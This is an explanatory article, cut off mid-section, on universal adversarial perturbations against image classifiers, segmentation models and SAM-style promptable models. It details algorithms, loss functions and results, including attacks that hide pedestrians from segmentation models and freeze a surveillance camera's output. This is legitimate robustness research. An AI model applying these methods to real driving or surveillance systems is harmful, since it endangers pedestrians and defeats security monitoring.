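# Universal adversarial perturbations against semantic segmentation, image retrieval and speech recognition

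## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and how does it fool an image classifier?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed, small change that makes a neural network give wrong outputs for most of the inputs it is added to. An attacker computes it once, then adds it to each photograph before feeding the result to the network. Researchers first showed this for image classifiers, which take in an image as a grid of numbers and return a single label such as "panda". Later work extended the attack to models that label every pixel, to image search and to speech recognition, using terms and basic tools from the work on classifiers.

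Adversarial perturbations were first reported a few years before universal ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximise the network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. An image changed in this way is an adversarial example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

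Those early perturbations had to be optimised separately for each image, with full knowledge of the model. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single pattern could fool a classifier on most images. The paper, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2017, gave the field its name and its first algorithm.

### Budget, goal and access

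A classifier gives image x the label f(x). A universal perturbation δ, which has one entry for every colour value in the image, must be small and must change the label, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), for most images x of the kind the classifier handles.

"Small" usually refers to the maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the size of the largest entry of δ. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value may change by more than ε, the attacker's budget. Most digital images store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed a change of 10, about 4% of that range. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists the same budget as a popular choice, written as 10/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum norm doesn't limit how many values may change, so a perturbation can use its full budget on every pixel.

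Success is usually measured by the fooling ratio, the share of test images whose label changes when the attacker adds δ. An untargeted attack aims for any change of label, while a targeted attack aims for one label the attacker chooses and is scored by the share of images that end up with that label. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) excludes images that already belonged to the target class from this count.

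Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two black-box approaches. The attacker can send the model many inputs and use its outputs to find a perturbation, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and use it unchanged on the real one. The second approach relies on transfer, the effect of a perturbation on a model or dataset that was not used to compute it. Huang and colleagues consider this approach more practical because making many queries is expensive and looks suspicious.

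### The gradient-sign step

The fooling ratio is hard to optimise directly. Each image's label either changes or stays the same, so a small change to δ almost always leaves the ratio unchanged, and the gradient doesn't show how to improve δ. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the model gets closer to failure. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) uses a typical surrogate for a universal attack, which compares the log-confidence of the correct class with that of the strongest wrong class, averaged over the images. Another common choice is the classifier's own training loss, which the attacker maximises.

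Given a loss, the standard move comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let J(θ, x, y) be the training loss of a model with parameters θ on image x with label y. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network by computing gradients with respect to θ, can just as well compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

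η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

A single step like this is fast but crude. The stronger version takes many smaller steps of size α and clips after each one. For a universal perturbation, the gradient comes from the loss averaged over a batch of images, L(δ):

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, ε)

Clipping sets any entry of the perturbation above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Huang and colleagues use steps of 0.5/255 and an ε of 12/255, so an entry starting from zero needs 24 steps in the same direction to reach the limit. Many implementations also clip the perturbed image so that its pixel values stay valid; the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents this as an option.

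Why should such tiny changes matter at all? The clearest answer comes from a linear model, which computes a score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and decides by whether the score is positive. Adding η changes the score by w·η. Under the maximum norm, the largest possible increase comes from choosing η = ε · sign(w): every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the score and nothing cancels. The total shift is

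w·η = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights have average size m, this equals εmn. It grows with the number of pixels, while the perturbation's maximum norm stays at ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose that the values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 10/255. Each change then shifts the score by only about 0.0004, but together they shift it by about 59 if they all have the right signs. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is around 0.15, nearly 400 times smaller, which is why ordinary noise of the same strength does much less harm.

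Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on handwritten digits. Their logistic regression model distinguished 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, but a gradient-sign step of ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. The pattern sign(w) depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image except for its sign. The sign matters with two classes, because a fixed pattern that turns 3s into 7s also makes real 7s harder to misclassify. It matters much less with 1,000 classes, because a pattern that pushed every image towards one class would fool the classifier on nearly every image outside that class.

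Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of the gradient-sign step supports this view. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, and tends to cross more of them than a path in a random direction. The linear model is therefore a good guide to how small changes add up, but a less reliable one to what a deep network does in detail.

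### DeepFool and the 2017 algorithm

The first universal attack did not use the gradient-sign step. Its building block was DeepFool, a per-input method that looks for the smallest push that changes a label, where the gradient-sign step spends the whole budget every time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start again from a linear classifier. Its decision boundary, the set of points where the score f(x) = w·x + b is zero, is a flat surface, and the shortest way across is straight towards it:

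r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

Here ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. With several classes there is one boundary for each rival class, and DeepFool moves toward the nearest. For a deep network, it computes a linear approximation of the network at the current point, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the image lands clearly past the boundary. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but the perturbations it finds are small. On GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, they averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for the gradient-sign method.

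The universal algorithm combines a series of such pushes. It takes a set of training images, a budget and a target fooling ratio, and runs as follows.

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next training image xᵢ and add the current δ. If the label already differs from that of the clean image, go on to the next image.
3. If the label is unchanged, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push Δδ that carries xᵢ + δ over a decision boundary.
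4. Add the push to δ and project the result back into the budget. Under the maximum norm this projection is the same clipping as before.
5. After a full pass, measure the fooling ratio on the training set. Stop if it exceeds the target; otherwise make another pass.

The repeated passes are necessary because a push that takes one image over its boundary can bring an earlier one back, and clipping can remove part of the push that an image needed. The algorithm stops at any perturbation that is good enough, so it can produce many different ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images five times for GoogLeNet and got five patterns that look alike but are nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

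They computed their perturbations on 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had never used. With each pixel value changed by at most 10 out of 255, the fooling ratio ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The ratios were almost the same as on the training set (84.0% against 85.4% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks). Even a perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

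On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed the label of 85% of the images, while random perturbations of the same magnitude changed 10%, so magnitude alone does not explain the effect. The paper attributed the gap partly to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images. The perturbations also fooled other networks, though unevenly. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, while the one computed on GoogLeNet fooled them on 39% to 46%. Most of the mislabelled images were assigned one of a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen beforehand.

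Fooling ratios count all changed labels, including changes from one wrong label to another and from a wrong label to the right one. In the DeepFool experiments, GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% of the validation images without any attack. A fooling ratio of 78.9% for that network therefore does not mean that the attack spoiled 78.9% of otherwise correct answers.

### Universal attacks on classifiers since then

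Most later methods drop DeepFool and the image-by-image loop. They average a surrogate loss over a batch of perturbed images and follow its gradient, as in the clipped update above. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches on the same networks and introduces a new method, DM-UAP. Before each update of δ, DM-UAP adjusts copies of the network's parameters and of the training images so that the network becomes more confident in its original labels. This means δ is trained on a network and images that are harder to attack than the originals. All the figures below are white-box fooling ratios in per cent, with 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255.

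| Network | 2017 algorithm, original figure | 2017 algorithm, 2025 re-run | Averaged loss, 2025 re-run | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (original figure: CaffeNet, a close variant) | 93.3 | 84.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 55.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 92.9 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 57.4 | 90.3 | 92.9 |

The re-run of the 2017 algorithm falls well short of the original figures on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. It is unclear why, and comparisons based on the re-run probably overstate the newer methods' advantage. But the plain averaged loss beats even the original figures on all five networks. Refinements to it matter most when data are scarce. With 500 training images, DM-UAP still reaches 88.1% on GoogLeNet, compared with 55.4% for the averaged loss alone. The refinements increase computing time on VGG-16 from 28 minutes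 to about two hours and twenty minutes, but an attacker only has to run the computation once.

Attackers have nearly solved the white-box problem on the standard convolutional networks of the mid-2010s. Recent work considers attackers who have less information. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses no training images and reports an average fooling ratio of 70.1% on other networks for a perturbation computed on GoogLeNet. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) also computes its perturbation on GoogLeNet, using evolutionary search, and the perturbation was more effective on the larger ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues attack CLIP, a family of models that learn from pairs of images and captions and serve as the visual part of many larger systems. Their surrogate loss uses no labels and instead measures the similarity between the model's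 internal vectors for the clean and perturbed images, which the attack reduces.

That change of loss points to two assumptions behind the 2017 algorithm, that each input has one label and that an attack succeeds by pushing the input over one decision boundary. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so each image has many thousands of boundaries, and crossing the nearest one may change the label of only one pixel. A retrieval system ranks stored images by their distance from the query. It has no class label to change, so the attack has to disturb the order near the top of the ranking. A speech recogniser returns a transcript of variable length, and one wrong letter changes the transcript but does hardly any harm.

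## How can one noise pattern control the label of every pixel?

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, building or person, from a fixed list. The result is a label map, a grid the size of the image that holds classes instead of colours. Uses include automated driving and video surveillance. Much of the attack research uses Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs whose label maps cover 19 classes.

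The simplest score for a label map is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class. Small objects barely affect it. If pedestrians fill 1% of an image, a model that never predicts "person" can still reach 99%. The usual score is therefore intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the overlap between the predicted region and the true region, divided by their combined area. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, their combined area is 120 pixels and the IoU is 67%. Mean IoU averages this over the classes, so pedestrians count as much as the road.

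Metzen, Kumar and colleagues extended universal perturbations to such models in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017). They attacked FCN-8s, which reuses the VGG-16 classifier to condense the image into a coarse feature map, then enlarges that map to full resolution. Without an attack, FCN-8s reached a mean IoU of 64.8% on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels.

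It wasn't clear in advance that one pattern could control all 524,288 labels in an image of that size. The noise has three colour values per pixel, but the attacker can't set them label by label, because each label depends on a wide area of the image. The areas for nearby pixels largely overlap, so a change that gives one pixel the label the attacker wants may give its neighbour the wrong one. For this reason, Metzen and colleagues suspected that segmentation leaves less room for adversarial perturbations than classification does.

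### Choosing a label map to aim for

The attack is targeted. For each training image x, the attacker specifies a complete label map t that the model should output. The surrogate loss is the ordinary classification loss averaged over all N pixels:

J(x + δ, t) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ(tᵢ)

Here pᵢ(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class at pixel i. The attacker builds t from the model's own predictions on clean images, so any collection of unlabeled street photographs is enough.

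Metzen and colleagues tried two kinds of target. A static target is one fixed label map used for every image. Their example was a mounted surveillance camera. The attacker saves the model's output for the empty scene and uses it as the target, so the model keeps producing that output even when burglars are in view.

A frozen label map would soon look wrong on a moving camera, so the dynamic target changes with the image. It removes one class and keeps everything else. The imagined case was an attacker who hides pedestrians from an emergency braking system. Take the model's prediction for the clean image and keep every label other than "person". Each "person" pixel i then gets the label of the closest pixel j outside the "person" regions, the one that minimises the squared distance

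(row of j − row of i)² + (column of j − column of i)²

A pedestrian in front of a house would turn mostly into building, with some pavement around the feet.

With a static target, the top left corner might have to become sky in every image, for example, so the noise there can always push the prediction toward sky. With a dynamic target, a pedestrian may stand anywhere, so the same noise has to change the label where there is a person and keep it where there isn't.

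### Computing the pattern

The loss L(δ) is the average of J over m training images. The attacker updates δ with the same clipped gradient-sign step used on classifiers, but now subtracts α · sign(∇L(δ)) to reduce the loss.

Metzen and colleagues started from a zero perturbation and took 60 steps of size α = 1 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. Each step used all 2,975 training images, for a total of 178,500 gradient computations.

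This much carries over from classifiers. Dense output brings new problems, and they added three devices to deal with them.

The first problem is that pixels that already have the target label can outweigh those that don't. The step follows the sign of a summed gradient, and pixels with the target label still contribute to that sum. For this loss, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the target class has size 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that class. A pixel at 90% confidence therefore still contributes 0.1. Ninety-nine such pixels contribute a combined 9.9, against at most 1 from a single pixel whose label is still wrong, so they determine the sign if their gradients point the opposite way. To prevent this, Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the model predicts the target class there with a confidence above 0.75. A classifier attack doesn't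 need this step, since each image has only one output to change.

The second device is a weight ω, which handles the imbalance between a few pedestrian pixels and a great deal of background. Write ℓᵢ for the loss at pixel i, P for the pixels the model originally labelled "person", and B for all the others:

J_ω = (1/N) · ( ω · Σ_{i in P} ℓᵢ + (1 − ω) · Σ_{i in B} ℓᵢ )

At ω = 0.5 this is half the ordinary loss, and the factor of one half doesn't affect a method that uses only the gradient's sign. If pedestrians fill 1% of the image, the two sums have equal total weight at ω = 0.99, because there are 99 background pixels weighted 0.01 for each pedestrian pixel weighted 0.99. Metzen and colleagues chose 0.9999, which in this example would give the pedestrians about 100 times the total weight of the background.

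A full-size pattern could also overfit, because its roughly 1.57 million adjustable values are enough to fit quirks of the training images. To reduce this risk, the attacker can optimise a smaller tile and repeat it across the image, averaging the gradient over the tiles as well as the images. Metzen and colleagues used a tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so the pattern consists of two identical halves. This halves the number of free values and means the same tile has to work equally well on both sides of the street.

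Only the pedestrian experiment used the weight and the tile. The static experiment ran with the plain loss and a full-size pattern.

### How good is 91%?

For the static target, Metzen and colleagues picked an arbitrary label map from Cityscapes and trained the noise on all 2,975 training images. They defined success as the share of pixels whose predicted label matches the target. At a budget of 10, the same as in the 2017 work on classifiers, success was 91.0% on the 500 validation images and 92.7% on the training images, so there was little overfitting even without tiles. They attributed this to the number of training images and to the target being the same for all of them. The noise even comes to resemble the target scene.

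Metzen and colleagues give no baseline for how many pixels would match the target without an attack. Many would, because street scenes have a lot in common, with road at the bottom, buildings at the sides and usually some sky.

Judging from later results, two Cityscapes scenes seem to agree on roughly half their pixels. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, rebuilt the attack for two newer networks, DeepLabv3+ and HRNet, with a larger budget of 25.5. They measured the share of pixels labeled wrongly compared with the true label map. It was only about 50% on Cityscapes, and they suggest that the attacked and target scenes coincide in areas such as street and sky. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with less in common, it was 63%. The estimate of half assumes that the model outputs the target perfectly, in which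 case its error equals the share of pixels on which the two scenes differ.

The last column below uses that figure to give the share of initially differing pixels that the attack must have converted, assuming half of all pixels matched from the start and continued to match.

| Budget ε | Success, training images | Success, validation images | Differing pixels converted, if half already matched |
|---|---|---|---|
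| 2 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 22% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 80.3% | 61% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 91.0% | 82% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 93% |

The estimate is uncertain because Maag and Fischer used other targets, and an attack that partly fails also leaves pixels correct, so the real overlap may be lower than half. Still, the 60.9% success rate in the top row may mean that the attack changed only about a fifth of the pixels that needed changing. The results at 10 and 20 remain strong after the correction.

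*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) got similar results by training a second neural network, the generator, to produce the noise. The generator turns one fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which is scaled to the budget and added to the photographs. The fooling loss trains the generator's parameters rather than the pixels directly. With the same target on FCN-8s, this method got 79.5%, 92.1% and 97.2% at budgets of 5, 10 and 20. These results are within about a point of the earlier figures and also lack a baseline.

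Their untargeted attack doesn't have this problem, because they scored it by mean IoU. One fixed pattern reduced the mean IoU of FCN-8s to 12.8% at a budget of 5, 4.0% at 10 and 2.1% at 20. At 4%, the label map is useless. On this network, the attacker loses little by using a single pattern for every image. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained a generator to make a new perturbation for each image, mean IoU fell to 6.9%, 2.1% and 0.4% at the same budgets. For the static target, the per-image version succeeded on 96.3% of pixels at a budget of 10, against 92.1% for the universal pattern.

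### Hiding pedestrians

The dynamic target is more worrying in practice, since a street scene that looks right apart from its missing pedestrians may not alarm anybody. Metzen and colleagues trained on the 1,700 Cityscapes images that contain pedestrians. They measured the share of pixels the model originally labelled "person" that get any other label after the attack, and the share of the remaining pixels that keep their original label. Neither measure uses the true label map, so both describe changes in the model's output rather than errors.

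Mean IoU would be a poor measure here because erasing one of 19 classes can lower it by at most 5.3 points, even if a braking system depends on detecting that class.

At a budget of 10 and ω = 0.9999, the noise hid 92% of pedestrian pixels on validation images and preserved 86% of the background. In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels in which pedestrians fill 1%, it would hide about 4,820 of the 5,243 pedestrian pixels. It would also change the labels of about 72,700 of the 519,045 background pixels (14%), or about 15 for each pedestrian pixel hidden. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed 1% and drops to about 3 if pedestrians fill 5% of the image, but in a typical street view most of the pixels that change label are background.

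The weight ω sets the terms of this trade. The last column again assumes 1% pedestrians.

| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved | Background pixels changed per pedestrian pixel hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no weighting) | 41% | 96% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% | 11 |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% | 12 |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% | 15 |

Without weighting, the attack mostly preserves the background and leaves more than half of the pedestrian pixels labeled as pedestrians. Raising the weight from 0.999 to 0.9999 hides four more percentage points of the pedestrian pixels but damages three more percentage points of the background, or roughly 74 extra background pixels for each extra pedestrian pixel. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed might stop at a lower weight.

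Raising the budget above 10 helped little. The share of pedestrian pixels hidden on validation images was 34% at a budget of 2, 81% at 5, 92% at 10 and 93% at 20. On the training images it reached 100% at 10, so the noise was already strong enough and the remaining failures came from overfitting. More training images and smaller tiles both helped, but smaller tiles did more harm to the background. Perturbations computed separately for each image hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly, so using one pattern for every image made the attack noticeably less effective for this target, unlike for the static one.

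The 92% average could mean that every pedestrian shrinks to a few specks, or that most vanish entirely and some stay whole. A braking system would treat these cases very differently. Metzen and colleagues also concede that the resulting label maps look patchy and would probably make a human suspicious on closer inspection. In Maag and Fischer's version of the attack, about 15% of all pixels ended up wrong, compared with 5% to 7% on clean images, which suggests a similar amount of unintended mislabeling on newer networks.

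### Noise computed without photographs

Both targets need a few thousand images of the right kind. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did without them. Their method, GD-UAP, feeds the noise alone into the network and tries to make the network's layers respond as strongly as possible:

Loss(δ) = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖ · ‖l₂(δ)‖ · … · ‖l_K(δ)‖ )

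Here lᵢ(δ) is the output of the i-th chosen convolutional layer when the input is δ alone, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling any one layer's response lowers the loss by the same amount, whether that layer's values are large or small. These strong responses to the noise are meant to overwhelm the features of a real image when the attacker adds the noise to it. The loss uses no labels, so the same method works on classifiers, segmentation models and networks that estimate depth.

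The noise quickly reaches its size limit, after which clipping cancels most updates. Mopuri and colleagues therefore halve the entire pattern whenever the share of entries at the limit stops rising, which keeps the pattern's shape and lets later updates change it. Noise with a maximum of 10 is also small next to a photograph with values up to 255, so a pattern that excites the layers by itself may have little effect when added to a photograph. An optional version of the method therefore adds random Gaussian images with the mean and range of real photographs during the optimisation. The method is called "data-free", but it does test the noise on 1,000 unrelated images to decide when to stop.

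The segmentation tests used Pascal VOC, a perturbation budget of 10 and four networks. FCN-Alex and FCN-8s-VGG belong to the same family as Metzen's network, and DL-VGG and DL-RN101 are two versions of DeepLab. The table gives mean IoU for attacks that use the Gaussian images.

| Network | Clean images | Random noise | GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 46.2% | 45.7% | 10.4% |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 65.5% | 64.3% | 39.1% |
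| DL-VGG | 62.1% | 61.1% | 35.4% |
| DL-RN101 | 74.9% | 73.4% | 58.7% |

As a baseline, random noise of the same strength lowers the score by at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the structure of the pattern. The damage also varies between networks. FCN-Alex's score collapses, while DL-RN101, which builds on the 101-layer ResNet, keeps more than three quarters of its score.

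Training on real photographs can make the noise stronger, but the choice of images matters. In the VOC training images, 65.4% of the pixels are background, so an attack trained on all of them focuses mostly on background. Mopuri and colleagues selected 2,833 images in which background fills less than half the frame. They measured each pattern's generalised fooling rate, which for segmentation is 100% minus the mean IoU between the model's outputs with and without the noise. On FCN-8s-VGG, the fooling rate rose from 61.2% with all the images to 67.2% with the selected ones, and the mean IoU against the true labels fell to 28.1%. Metzen's weight ω addresses the same imbalance by reweighting pixels instead of selecting images.

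Even so, 28.1% is far above the 4.0% that Poursaeed and colleagues reached on FCN-8s with the same budget. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that an attacker gains a lot from a loss that targets the labels directly.

### Less conspicuous changes

An untargeted attack that wrecks the whole label map is easy to spot. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) wanted the altered output to look like an ordinary scene to a person. To achieve this, they gave up universality and used a generator network that produces a new perturbation for each photograph in one pass. The attack is fast, but it is included here as a comparison because it is not universal.

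Chen and colleagues tried three manipulations, all on people and riders. To make a person vanish, they replaced each "person" label with the model's second most likely class for that pixel, which tends to fit the surroundings and avoids a search for the nearest background pixel. They also inserted fake people, using outlines borrowed from elsewhere, and combined the two methods to make a person seem to have moved. During training, a second branch of the generator learns to predict the correct label map of the clean photograph. They reasoned that a generator that has learned the layout of the scene would place its noise better. On Cityscapes, adding this branch raised the share of person and rider pixels that the attack relabeled from 62.9% to 74.7%.

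With a perturbation budget of 10 against FCN-8s on Cityscapes, the vanishing attack changed the labels of 74.7% of the target pixels and preserved the labels of 91.4% of the rest. Inserting fake people was easier, with 91.3% of target pixels changed and 92.8% of the rest preserved. Moving people was hardest, with 67.7% changed and 88.7% preserved.

At ω = 0.99, Metzen's single fixed pattern hid 83% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 91% of the background. That is slightly better than the 74.7% Chen and colleagues reached by tailoring a pattern to each image, with the same dataset, budget and type of network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two groups trained their own networks, Chen and colleagues also targeted riders, and Metzen and colleagues counted any change away from "person" as a success. The generator behind the 74.7% was also small, at 4% of the size of the network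 it attacked. A generator twice as large as the attacked network scored 96.3%, but the paper describes this figure as a success rate in one place and as the share of manipulated target pixels in another. If the figure includes the preserved background, it is a poor measure of how many people disappeared.

### What about current models?

FCN-8s dates from 2015, and Metzen and colleagues asked whether other architectures would be more robust. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) ran both of the Metzen group's attacks on five later networks, with mean IoUs between 77% and 82% on clean Cityscapes images. Three are convolutional (PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+) and two are transformers (SETR and SegFormer), which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image. Attacks with a static target again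 caused around half of all pixels to be mislabelled. Across all the attacks Maag and colleagues tested, most of them per-input, the transformers were often more robust than the convolutional networks, and SegFormer tended to do better than SETR.

The newer models are relatively robust, but they have no general resistance to small changes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested SegFormer and Mask2Former, another transformer-based model, on ADE20K, a large set of varied scenes. The attack computed a separate perturbation for each image in 40 steps, with a budget of only 2/255. SegFormer's mean IoU fell to 3.8% and Mask2Former's to 0.35%. Mask2Former had looked slightly more robust than other models in a 20-step test, but the benchmark concludes that it is merely harder to attack. A universal attack still needs one pattern that works on nearly every image. That requirement weakened the attack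 only slightly on FCN-8s, but it may weaken it more on Mask2Former.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026, and the closest test of a universal attack uses a plainly visible patch. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) optimised a single patch of 200 by 200 pixels, which covers 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, without limiting its colour values to small changes. They trained it on SegFormer and the smallest PIDNet, then measured mean IoU on both and on four other convolutional networks. Mean IoU fell from 74.3% to 67.8% on SegFormer, from 90.4% to 75.3% on the largest PIDNet, and by 7 to 14 points on the other networks. A random patch lowered it by less than one point on every network.

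The patch does real damage while covering a fiftieth of the image, but far less than full-image noise does to FCN-8s. The attack also isn't fully universal, because the pattern is fixed but its position depends on the photograph. The patch goes where SegFormer's initial predictions are least certain, usually around poles. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this placement worked better than a central or random one.

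None of this shows how well a faint, fixed, full-image pattern would work against Mask2Former or the best fixed-class models of 2026. Recent work on universal noise has also turned to models that segment whatever a user points at without assigning it a class. Its results may not apply to fixed-class models. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which attacks the promptable video model SAM2, warns that its perturbation may fail on traditional segmentation models because they output class labels.

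## Do universal attacks still work on segmentation models that take prompts?

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines objects without naming them. In this task, called promptable segmentation, a user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model returns a mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the indicated object. SAM has no list of classes, so the attacks on fixed-class models, which push each pixel towards or away from a label, have no labels to target.

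*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended promptable segmentation to video, and *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) let users use a short phrase to name what they want segmented.

| Model | Prompt | Output | New obstacle for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | point or box | mask of one object in an image | the prompt is unknown in advance |
| SAM2 | point, box or mask on any frame | mask of one object through a video | the model remembers earlier frames |
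| SAM3 | also a phrase such as "yellow school bus", or example objects | masks of all matching objects, or none | the model first judges whether the concept is there at all |

A universal perturbation δ now has to work for images x and prompts p that the attacker hasn't seen. If f(x, p) is the mask the model returns and y is the true one, the attacker wants to minimise the average over x and p of

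IoU( f(x + δ, p), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Mean IoU therefore has a slightly different meaning here. It is the average overlap between returned and true masks, with no averaging over classes.

In all three models, an image encoder turns the picture into features before the model uses the prompt, so noise that corrupts those features can worsen the result for every prompt.

### DarkSAM and the original model

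An attacker doesn't know which prompt a user will give, so in *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked many prompts at once. For each training image, they drew ten random points or boxes, ran SAM on each, and merged the masks into a rough map of everything a user might ask for, which became the attack's target. Ten prompts worked better than one, but increasing the number towards 100 weakened the attack, perhaps because the merged masks became redundant.

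The loss has two parts. SAM gives each pixel a number, positive for the object and negative for the background. The spatial part uses squared error to pull the object's values towards −1 and the background's values towards +1, which turns the mask inside out. The frequency part splits the image with a wavelet transform, a standard way of separating fine texture from coarse structure. It rewards changes in texture and penalises changes in structure, because earlier work had suggested that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. With D_low and D_high for the squared differences between clean and perturbed images in the two bands, the whole loss is

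J = J_spatial + 0.1 · (D_low − 0.01 · D_high)

With 100 training images and a budget of 10/255, this attack nearly disabled SAM. On ADE20K, mean IoU fell from 65.4% to 0.4% with point prompts and from 74.6% to 4.9% with box prompts. Older universal methods had much less effect on the same model. The 2017 algorithm lowered mean IoU by at most 8 points, and a later gradient-based version by at most 12. Testing SAM only with attacks carried over from classifiers would therefore have overstated its robustness.

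The type of prompt matters too. The table averages the published results over all 16 combinations of four source datasets and four test datasets.

| Prompts used to compute the noise | Prompts used in the test | Clean mean IoU | Mean IoU under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| points | points | 64.0% | 4.4% |
| boxes | points | 64.0% | 9.4% |
| boxes | boxes | 76.9% | 10.4% |
| points | boxes | 76.9% | 39.7% |

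Noise computed with point prompts leaves SAM with about half of its performance when users draw boxes. A box gives the model the object's extent as well as its position, so the model relies less on the image features that the noise damages. An attacker who doesn't know how people will prompt the model is better off computing the noise with box prompts.

### Why did SAM2 hold up?

DarkSAM is much less effective against SAM2 than against SAM. *Vanish into Thin Air*, which comes from largely the same group, tested it on both models using two video datasets, YouTube-VOS and MOSE, with a budget of 10/255. DarkSAM cut SAM's performance by 98.25% relative to its clean score, but SAM2's by only 22.26%.

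The paper attributes this to SAM2's use of information beyond the current frame. SAM2 stores the user's prompt for reuse on later frames and keeps a memory bank with features of recent frames. A memory attention module combines these features with those of the current frame before the model draws a mask. In one experiment, adding noise to a single middle frame did little damage, while disturbing the stored features of earlier frames visibly damaged the current mask. In another, DarkSAM noise computed on the first frame and added to all later ones did little harm even at 32/255.

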